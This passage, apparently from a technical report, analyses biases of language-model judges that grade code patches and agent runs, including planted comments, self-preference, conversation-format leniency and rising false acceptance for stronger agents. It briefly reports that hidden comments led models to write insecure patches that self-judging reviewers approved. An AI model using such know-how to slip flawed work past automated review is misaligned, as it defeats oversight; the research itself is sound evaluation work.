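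This could be halo, but an accurate summary of a program is also likely to be adequate and to describe its context and design correctly. The overall ranking also combines the separate ones, which raises the correlations. But the lower figure for conciseness shows that the judge did not copy one ranking to every criterion.

Other research measures how much each criterion counts. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) grouped the rubric items that affect preferences between programs into themes, 11 of which match established criteria for software quality. On six of the 11, at least one judge's preferences differed from the developers'. These differences don't measure halo, because a judge can give readability too much weight in its overall preference without letting it change the correctness score.

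The data for a proper test would be easy to collect. Several judges could score the same patches on every criterion, once with all the criteria in a single call and once with a separate call for each. Running the patches against a test suite would check correctness independently of the judges. If tidier patches got higher correctness scores than equally correct but untidy ones, and the difference shrank with separate calls, that would be good evidence of illusory halo.

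### Comments, names and unused functions

Much more is known about how irrelevant features affect a single verdict on code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to beginners' programming contest problems in each of five languages. They removed all comments, then made one change at a time without altering the program's behavior. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 read the task and the program, reasoned about them, and judged whether the program was correct.

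The table gives the share of Python programs that two of the judges accepted. For incorrect programs, this is the false acceptance rate.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, incorrect | Llama 3.1 70B, correct | Llama 3.1 70B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 49.0% | 16.5% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 83.3% | 41.9% |
| Comment: written by an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 46.2% | 16.5% |
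| Comment: written by a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 49.5% | 15.1% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 18.1% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.4% | 17.2% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept more programs of both kinds, as a drop in severity would. If all the programs of each kind were equally good, the drop would be 0.5 to 0.8 logits for GPT-4o and 1.3 to 1.6 for Llama.

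Comments describing the wrong task usually made the judges stricter. Across all judges and languages, these comments changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote the code, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for an unused function. The judges were supposed to decide only whether the program worked, so they should have ignored misleading comments, though a reviewer might reasonably object to them in other settings. The average effect of all the changes was similar in every language, from 7.4 points in C++ to 8.0 in Python.

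Adding a lot of irrelevant code had a clearer effect than adding a little. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 89% for correct Python programs and from 37% to 53% for incorrect ones. Moon and colleagues point out that the extra functions also made the programs longer, so the effect may come from length rather than apparent complexity.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict only partly helped. The average effect of the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Its accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini never ran the tests, so these results are weak evidence about judges that can run tests.

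### Notes attached to unchanged code

Zhao and colleagues put the irrelevant information in the judge's prompt and left the code unchanged. The judge chose the better of two answers, A and B, after reading a note that described them differently, for example by calling A a refined revision and B an unrefined draft. The table shows how often two small open models picked the better of two generated programs when it was answer A and when it was answer B.

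| Note about A | Qwen3-4B, A better | Qwen3-4B, B better | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, A better | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Long self-justification | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the confident-sounding answer about 92% of the time, whether or not it was the better one. The long self-justification had the opposite effect, making both models less likely to choose A.

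A GPT judge was more accurate without notes, but notes still affected its choices. When it had to choose the better set of tests, a note saying that A had rich formatting and trivia lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. The "refined" label raised its accuracy on code repair from 82.9% to 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues reported the GPT results only with the better answer in position A, so the increase may only mean that the label drew the judge to A. Both orders are necessary because, in the Qwen results, the same label lowered accuracy when B was better.

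### Faros AI's audit of its own judge

Faros AI's *The effort halo* studies the judge the company uses to compare coding agents. The company sells software for managing AI-assisted engineering, so it has a commercial interest in the judge's reputation. For each task, one model explores the code base and writes a weighted checklist. Another model then scores each patch from 0 to 1 against the checklist, without running the code or being told who wrote it.

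Faros AI looked at patches that had failed the tests on 217 tasks that all seven models in the comparison had attempted. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. Average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote the patch. Some failures are closer to success than others, so the company then kept only patches that passed none of the tests for their task. The differences remained, and the highest average, 0.86, went to a model that had solved only 16% of the tasks, ahead of one that had solved 33%.

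The scores also varied with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another. Failed patches by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40 with the same two harnesses.

Comments seemed a likely cause of the unexpectedly high scores, because the models that received those scores also wrote more comments. Faros AI tested this by changing the comments in failed patches but not the code. Adding neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009, adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the original comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

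Logging and error handling were even more closely associated with unexpectedly high scores. But when the company added both, along with professional comments, to 149 failed Python patches, the average score fell by 0.05. It also fell in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The largest drop in Python was on checklist items about staying within the task's scope. Logging and error handling were also too rare in the original patches to explain the differences between models.

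Faros AI concludes that the judge favors an overall style, in how a patch organizes its logic and divides up the work, and calls this the effort halo. It reached that conclusion by elimination and did not test it directly by changing a patch's style. Two patches that pass no tests can still differ in quality, because a patch can meet most of a checklist and fail every test over one missing piece. Faros AI found that mechanical faults such as a broken import explained only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified, but a missing piece of logic could have the same effect. A different harness can also improve a patch's substance, not only its style.

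An impression of careful work might raise the scores on many checklist items at once, which would be halo across criteria. The audit reports the effect of style only on total scores, so the effort halo is not yet evidence of this either. Correlating the residuals on separate items would help to test whether one impression affects many of them.

Faros AI now treats two models as tied if their average scores differ by less than about 0.07, which corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Larger differences still ranked the models reliably.

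### Why comments swayed some judges and not others

The two studies' results conflict most directly on self-praise in incorrect code. In Moon and colleagues' study, the comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on Python by 12 points. Similar comments had almost no effect on Faros AI's judge.

Faros AI's checklist is a plausible reason for the difference. Moon and colleagues asked for one verdict on the whole program, which a comment could sway. Faros AI asked whether the patch met specific requirements, and a general claim that the code is correct is poor evidence that it meets any of them. The results for superfluous code fit this explanation. Unused functions eventually made Gemini more lenient, while patches with unnecessary logging lost points on Faros AI's checklist because the logging fell outside the task.

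The comments may also have stood out more in Moon and colleagues' programs, which were short and had no other comments. Faros AI changed patches from real projects, where comments are common. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured, because a small change in a judge's opinion can reverse a yes-or-no verdict but barely move an average on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newer models may be less swayed by claims about the code they grade, but the evidence is mixed. Li's more recent patch judges hardly changed their verdicts when they also saw the agent's final message. But Brown and colleagues' judges often reversed correct verdicts after reading a false note from an expert, even though they could run the code. Judges may have learned to discount an author's claims about its own work but still defer to an apparent outside authority.

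No study has yet given the same judges the same patches with and without a checklist, so the explanations remain hard to separate. Faros AI's result is good evidence that simple comments do not sway one company's judge, but it does not show the same for other judges, especially those that return a single verdict without a checklist. A team can easily test its own judge by adding a comment to patches with known test results and having the judge grade them again.

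## Bias that depends on which model wrote the code

A judge can be strict with one agent's patches and lenient with another's, even when the patches are equally good. This is a form of differential rater functioning. To measure it, an analyst adds a term to the many-facet Rasch model for each pairing of a judge *j* with a model *m* that wrote the code:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − αⱼ − φⱼₘ − τₖ

φ is positive when the judge is stricter with that author than usual and negative when it is more lenient. The φ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each author because α already accounts for the judge's general severity and θ for the quality of the patches.

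Suppose agents X and Y write equally good patches, all of quality 1, and judges A and B both have severity 0. Judge A is one logit more lenient than usual with X and one logit stricter with Y. Judge B does the reverse. On the five-point scale used earlier, the expected scores are:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.65 |
| Judge B | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.65 |
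| Agent's average | 3.65 | 3.65 | |

A model with one severity number per judge estimates that the two judges are equally strict and the two agents equally good. It predicts a score of 3.65 in every cell, which is off by 0.65 points each time. If a project merges patches that score 4 or more, X's patches have an 87% chance of being merged under judge A, and Y's have a 26% chance. Under judge B, X's chance is 26% and Y's is 87%.

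Estimating φ takes a lot of data, since 12 judges and 35 agents form 420 pairings and each needs enough scores. A simpler method is to estimate a judge's severity separately under each condition and compare the results. Sachdeva and Boudol did this to check whether reversing the order of the questions in their hate-speech survey made a model stricter.

### Why the term needs a reference outcome

The scores in the example fit other explanations equally well. The table shows three of them, in logits. A positive error means the judge overrates the agent's patches.

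| | Both judges biased | Only B biased | Only A biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of X's patches | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality of Y's patches | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge A's error on X / Y | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 |
| Judge B's error on X / Y | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 | 0 / 0 |

The scores show only that A rates X two logits above Y, while B rates Y two logits above X. The model attributes bias to both judges because the φ terms are required, by convention, to sum to zero. Each φ therefore measures favoritism relative to the other judges on the panel.

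Favoritism that all the judges share doesn't appear in φ, because the model attributes it to better code. The same happens when every judge overlooks the same security hole. A reference outcome, such as test results, can reveal the shared error. Among patches for the same issue that failed the tests, the analyst can check whether the judges accept X's more often than Y's.

### Preference for the judge's own code

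Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own work. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for it by having them judge short functions written by one another and by people. The paper's bias coefficient is the share of an author's functions that the judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests. The table gives the coefficients for Java, excluding three small models whose verdicts were nearly useless.

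| Judge | DeepSeek Coder 33B's code | CodeLlama 13B's | CodeLlama 34B's | GPT-3.5's | GPT-4's | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.47 |

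GPT-4's highest coefficient, 0.41, is for its own code. Part of that reflects GPT-4's general leniency as a judge, and the other judges also overrate GPT-4's code. Removing each judge's average and each code-writing model's average from the 25 coefficients for model-written code leaves GPT-4 favoring itself by about 0.07, or seven percentage points. The corresponding values for the other four judges are between −0.05 and +0.01. Crupi and colleagues likewise found a statistically significant self-preference only in GPT-4, and classified the effect as negligible in size.

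The negative coefficients for human-written code are partly a product of the study's design, so they are weaker evidence of bias against human programmers than they appear. The study kept only problems whose human-written function passed the tests. A judge can therefore err on those functions only by rejecting them, and the coefficient can't rise above zero. GPT-4's coefficient of −0.47 means that it wrongly rejected 47% of them, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions, so some bias against human code may exist. But the gap may also arise because the models probably wrote correct functions mostly for the easier problems, which would also be easier to judge.

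These judges are now several generations old. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference in newer judges on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems. The paper reports self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means a judge treats its own outputs the same as other models'. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge correctly identified as its own.

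One theory is that judges favor any text they find predictable, which includes their own. But among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48. On HealthBench, which covers medical questions, it was only 1.03, so predictability may explain more of the preference there.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that models tend to be better at judging the tasks they are better at solving, and that earlier studies had not separated this from bias. When a judge's own program fails, the problem is hard for that judge, so it might overlook the same fault in another model's program. A fair test compares the judge's verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures at the same problem.

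Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two outside models score 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, only three of which asked for code. They treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The bias measure is the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the corresponding share when neither answer was its own.

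Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Bias scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models pick a winner on each of five criteria and then counted the votes, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

The subtraction leaves some other causes of apparent self-preference in place. In the baseline, either answer can be the one whose wins are counted, so it mainly reflects how consistently the judge chooses when the order changes. A judge that likes long answers and writes them would still appear to favor itself. Comparing its choices with other judges' choices on the same pairs would help separate its taste from the general appeal of its answers.

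### Preference for the model family

A judge may also favor models from its own family, which often share training data and methods. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open-weight families. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers.

The obvious measure takes one judge and compares its support for its own family with its support for the others. "Support" here is the share of comparisons that a family wins, with a half for ties and for pairs where changing the order changed the winner. This measure confuses favoritism with quality, because a judge from the strongest family should prefer that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues instead compare different judges' support for the same family:

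| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Difference within the judge's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored answers from their own model families by the same amount. If we look only at the judges' own verdicts, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

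Let b be a family's general strength and γ the extra support it gets from its own judge, each averaging zero. With four families, the difference within one judge's verdicts is 4/3 × (b + γ), while the difference between judges is 4/3 × γ, which doesn't depend on the family's strength.

Two people agreed on verdicts for 248 of the comparisons, which provided a separate check on quality. Adding those verdicts to the statistical model only changed the estimated family preference from 0.370 to 0.382 on the logit scale. Adding a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimate by 61% in the full data. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else about an answer could both make it predictable and lead the judge to prefer it.

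The study used general prompts and did not test tasks such as code, where a reference outcome can show which answer is right. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also compares each judge with outside judges of the same answer. It reports that judges favored answers from their own model family about as much as they favored their own answers.

The evidence of family preference is weak for agents. Li reanalyzed the verdicts of 15 evaluators on web-browsing sessions by four agents, using experts' verdicts as the reference. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed sessions 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but all the other evaluators also accepted Claude's failures more often, by an average of 5.0 points. A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, close to the average of 6.7 points less. Most of the difference came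 from the agent being judged rather than the judge.

### Leniency caused by the conversation format

Coding agents often review a patch in the same conversation in which they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this can make a model rate the same patch more leniently. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

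To study code correctness, Khullar and colleagues had the models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate them, and used the tests as the reference outcome. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

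| Where Claude Sonnet 4 rated the patch | Its own patches | Fixed patches from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | |
| After an earlier turn containing the patch | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same reply as the patch | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The format did little harm when the patch came from another source. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of patches could therefore find almost perfect separation and miss the problem that appears when the agent reviews its own work.

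The extra leniency was greatest for incorrect patches, so the ratings became worse at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. If the format had raised every rating equally, the AUROC would not have changed. A Rasch model could represent the shift with a term for the combination of judge, author and format, but it would need another term for patch quality to represent the greater leniency toward incorrect patches.

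The effect can also change whether a judge decides to merge code. In one experiment, comments hidden in the code base led the models to write insecure patches. A judge was up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own work. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect. Saying that the judge itself, another model or nobody in particular had written it typically changed a model's average harm rating by less than half a point out of ten. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that revealing the authors' identities slightly reduced self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in either direction, so stated authorship may matter more in other settings. Still, removing the author's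 name from a prompt is unlikely to remove these biases.

The team can easily remedy the format effect by copying the patch into a new conversation and asking for the review there, which only requires processing the context again. It is less clear how much this would help with difficult patches. A baseline of 0.99 suggests that the failures in this experiment were easy to recognize, whereas Li's judges accepted many failing patches even though they saw them in a new conversation.

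### Some authors' code is harder to judge

Judges can also make more mistakes on one model's code without favoring that model. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, one correct and one incorrect. The same model had written both solutions in a pair, so favoring a particular model could not help a judge choose between them. The table shows how often five of the judges picked the correct solution, where guessing would give 50%.

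| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code | Gemini 2.5 Flash's code | Gemini 2.5 Pro's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4% | 77.6% | 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 88.2% | 72.3% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| Average of 12 judges | 79.5% | 69.3% | 62.1% |

Eleven of the 12 judges were most accurate on Claude's code. QwQ-32B was 27 points more accurate on Claude's code than on Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge, was 12 points more accurate.

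The three judges that had also written the code were no more accurate on their own work. After adjusting for each judge's average and each author's average, they were 1 to 3 points less accurate on their own pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges respond to coding style or formatting as well as correctness. The problems may also differ in difficulty from one code-writing model to another. The benchmark included a model's solutions to a problem only if the model produced both a correct and an incorrect one, so a stronger model contributed pairs from harder problems. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the problem, an analyst has to compare several models' incorrect solutions to the same problem.

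### False acceptance rises with the agent's ability

Li's study of patches makes that comparison on a large scale. All 35 submissions used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line, so the agents differed mainly in the model and its settings. The agents' success rates on the 250 issues ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. The three judges didn't know which agent had written a patch. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

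The median false acceptance rates given earlier conceal wide variation between agents:

| Judge | Lowest false acceptance rate for any agent | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% |

Different agents fail on different issues, which could account for some of this range. Li therefore compared each agent's failing patches with other agents' failing patches on the same issue. Li then shuffled the agents' names among patches for the same issue that had the same test result. If a judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the shuffled data should have looked like the real data. For all three judges, the differences between agents were larger in the real data than in any of 9,999 shuffles.

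The judges were more likely to accept a failing patch if it came from a stronger agent. The correlation between an agent's success rate and its excess false acceptance was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. False acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Near an acceptance rate of 50%, that is a shift of about one logit.

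The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' passing patches, but this increase was smaller than the one for failing patches. The judges were therefore worse at telling good patches from bad when the agents were stronger, which greater leniency alone would not necessarily cause.

Li later repeated the analysis on the same issues with eight submissions that used OpenHands, a different agent program, and found an average correlation of 0.94. This shows that the pattern is not limited to one agent program, but it does not show that the pattern holds on new tasks, because the issues were the same.

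Errors in the tests do not appear to explain the pattern. GPT-5.5 checked a sample of the test results against the maintainers' fixes, and the share it disputed was unrelated to the agent's success rate. If faulty tests had often rejected strong agents' correct patches, it should have disputed more of those agents' results.

These errors make upgrades look better than they are. Each judge compared 20 pairs of older and newer agents, and across all 60 comparisons the judges overstated the improvement by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Some errors were much larger. One update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini estimated a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol estimated a gain of 9.6.

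A judge can also favor the weaker agent. On the retail tasks in Li's customer-service data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The likely cause is the policy violation discussed under severity, calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, but GPT-4o did it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. Family preference may also have contributed, since GPT-4o and GPT-6 Sol are both OpenAI models. But GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, was more lenient toward Claude's failures than toward GPT-4o's.

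### Do stronger agents fail more plausibly?

The natural explanation is that a strong agent's failing patches are closer to correct than a weak agent's. A strong agent's patch may change the right file in a sensible way and miss a single edge case, while a weak agent's may not address the issue at all. The study doesn't measure how close each patch is to correct, so it can't test this explanation directly.

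Li tested a related prediction that, if near misses are convincing, judges should accept more failures on issues that most other agents solved, because those failures are more likely to be near misses. This held for the web agents, but the opposite was true for the patches. As the share of other agents that solved an issue rose from none to all, the acceptance rate for failing patches fell by 38 to 48 percentage points, depending on the judge.

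This result removes what would have been the main support for the near-miss explanation, but it does not refute it. The number of agents that solve an issue reflects the issue more than any particular failing patch. If nearly every agent solves an issue, the judge may also understand it well, which would help it spot any mistake.

Style is another possible cause of this bias. Stronger models may write patches that look more professional whether or not they work, an effect like the effort halo that Faros AI proposed. The agent's account of its work is a less likely cause, because the judges in Li's main analysis never saw it and adding it later made no clear difference.

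A better test would measure how close each failing patch is to being correct, for example by having engineers who don't know which agent wrote it estimate how much work it still needs. If the judges accepted equally close failures from strong and weak agents equally often, plausibility would explain the pattern. If they still accepted strong agents' failures more often, style or some other property would be the more likely cause.

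The remedy depends on the cause. A judge that overlooks a missing edge case needs better tests or more of the surrounding code, whereas a judge swayed by style may need a checklist or training on well-presented code that fails. Training the agent could also make the problem worse. Li cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training a model with human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

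### Judging agents stronger than the judge

As agents improve, a judge can contribute less even while the code it accepts gets better. In this invented example, each agent submits 100 patches, and the judge's error rates change in the direction that Li found:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 30 | 75 |
| Passing patches the judge accepts | 24 | 69 |
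| Failing patches the judge accepts | 28 of 70 | 19 of 25 |
| Share of accepted patches that fail | 54% | 22% |

The project gets better code from the stronger agent mostly because that agent writes fewer failing patches. If every patch were accepted, 25% of the stronger agent's would fail, and the judge lowers the share of failures among accepted patches only to 22%. With the weaker agent, the judge lowers it from 70% to 54%. If the team relaxes human review because fewer bad patches now get through, it will be relying on the judge when the judge catches a smaller share of failures than it did with the weaker agent.

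Li's results do not show what happens when an agent is more capable than its judge, because the study did not measure how well the judges could solve the issues themselves. GPT-6 Sol is newer than the models behind many of the agents, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, yet its false acceptance rose with the agent's ability as clearly as the other judges' did. A more capable judge had a lower error rate but still showed this pattern. It is reasonable to expect more errors when the agent is stronger than the judge, though how many more is unknown.

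All three judges were more lenient toward the failures of stronger agents. The test results revealed this leniency, but a Rasch model fitted to the verdicts alone would mostly attribute it to better patches, so the judge-by-author term would show little of it. The reference outcomes also have to come from the current agent, since Li found that using error rates measured on an agent's predecessor usually made the comparison between the two less accurate.

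## Human and model raters on one scale

Test results can reveal leniency that a whole panel of judges shares, but only toward faults that tests can catch. For readability, scope or ease of maintenance, the usual reference is the opinion of human reviewers, who have biases of their own. Researchers have used the many-facet Rasch model to compare people and language models in three ways:

- A joint fit analyzes all the scores together. Each patch gets one quality estimate based on everyone's scores, so the group that supplies more scores has more say in what counts as good.
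- A human-anchored fit first estimates the quality of each patch and the difficulty of each criterion from human scores alone. It then keeps those values fixed and estimates only the models' severity and the thresholds. People define quality, so any disagreement with them counts against the models.
- Separate fits analyze the human scores and the model scores independently and compare the results afterward. Each group defines quality for itself.

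Suppose two people and ten judges score two patches on the five-point scale used earlier. The first patch is correct but untidy, and its estimated quality is 1 from the people's scores and −1 from the judges' scores. The second patch is tidy but faulty, and its estimates are reversed. All twelve raters are equally severe overall, and the thresholds stay the same in every fit.

| | Joint fit | Human-anchored fit | Separate fits |
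|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the correct patch | −0.7 | 1 | 1 for people, −1 for judges |
| Quality of the faulty patch | 0.7 | −1 | −1 for people, 1 for judges |
| Size of the people's residuals | 1.2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the judges' residuals | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | 0 |

In the joint fit, the correct patch's scores average (2 × 3.7 + 10 × 2.3) / 12, or 2.5, which matches a quality of about −0.7. An analyst using this fit to look for unreliable raters would pick out the two people, even though they are right, while one using the human-anchored fit would pick out the judges. The separate fits show no problem within either group, so the analyst would see the conflict only by comparing the two sets of quality estimates. Running the patches against good tests would show which group is right about correctness, a check that isn't available in studies of essays and summaries.

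### A joint fit of ten models and two people

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, fitted human and model raters jointly on essays by 30 American students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two emails. Two certified examiners and ten models gave all 120 texts an overall score from 0 to 6 and scored them on three criteria. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) applies a similar design to answers marked 0 or 1.

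The table shows the results for the overall scores. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a rater's scores rank the students across the four tasks, with 1 as the maximum. Agreement is the range, across tasks, of the quadratically weighted kappa with the first examiner.

| Rater | Severity in logits | Infit | Cronbach's alpha | Agreement with examiner 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
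| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Examiner 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.71 | |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.72 |

Jiao and colleagues call ChatGPT 4 the most neutral rater because its severity is closest to zero, which is the average of the twelve raters, ten of them models. The two human examiners average −0.5, so ChatGPT 4 is about half a logit stricter than they are. Judging by the overall scores, all ten models are stricter than the human average. The zero point also depends on which models are in the panel. If the differences between the remaining raters stayed the same, dropping Gemini 2.0 would raise every other rater's severity by 0.11 and make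 DeepSeek V3 the most neutral.

A neutral rater can still be inaccurate. ChatGPT 4's agreement with the first examiner was only 0.39 on one of the stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o did better, and on some tasks their overall scores agreed with an examiner's more closely than the two examiners' scores agreed with each other. On the scores for completing the task, however, the examiners agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with any model.

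The examiners had the lowest infit, which Jiao and colleagues interpret as possible central tendency. A simpler explanation is that a joint fit estimates the expected random variation from the whole panel, so two careful raters among ten noisier ones will look too predictable.

The models' severity also varied by criterion. DeepSeek V3 was 0.2 logits stricter than the first examiner on completing the task and 1.2 logits stricter on language use. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis presented in April 2026, reports that a model scoring English writing matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. A model judging code could likewise match developers' severity on average while being too strict about style and too lenient about correctness.

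The first examiner had given the models scored examples and guidance, which may have raised their agreement with that examiner. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), also warns that thirty students are too few to rank the models. The results are more useful as a demonstration of the method.

### A scale fixed by people

Sachdeva and Boudol took their human scale from a survey in which 11,143 people labeled 50,070 social media comments for hate speech. They had nine models rate 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. They kept the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty fixed at the values from the human scale.

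All nine models had lower severity than the median person, from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3. In this survey's Rasch formula, low severity means that a model flags comments readily, so a content moderator would probably call Llama the strictest of the nine. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4, and 3.6 times as high for Llama, as for a rater of severity 0.

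Among a larger group of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so more capable models tended to flag less. Severity, and therefore a model's place on the human scale, also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the survey's questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly more reluctant to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the less hateful answer rose by a factor of 1.84.

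The models differed from people by a statistically significant amount in 30 of the 90 pairings of model and question. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity would predict. They were generally less likely than predicted to answer yes to the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. In one case, about 88% of each group said that a comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious questions more literally.

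Agreement among the models did not reveal this problem. Of the survey's ten questions, the general hate-speech question had the second-highest agreement among the models but the lowest agreement between the models and the median human answer. A single correction for severity would not fix the problem, because the models answered yes too often on some questions and too rarely on others.

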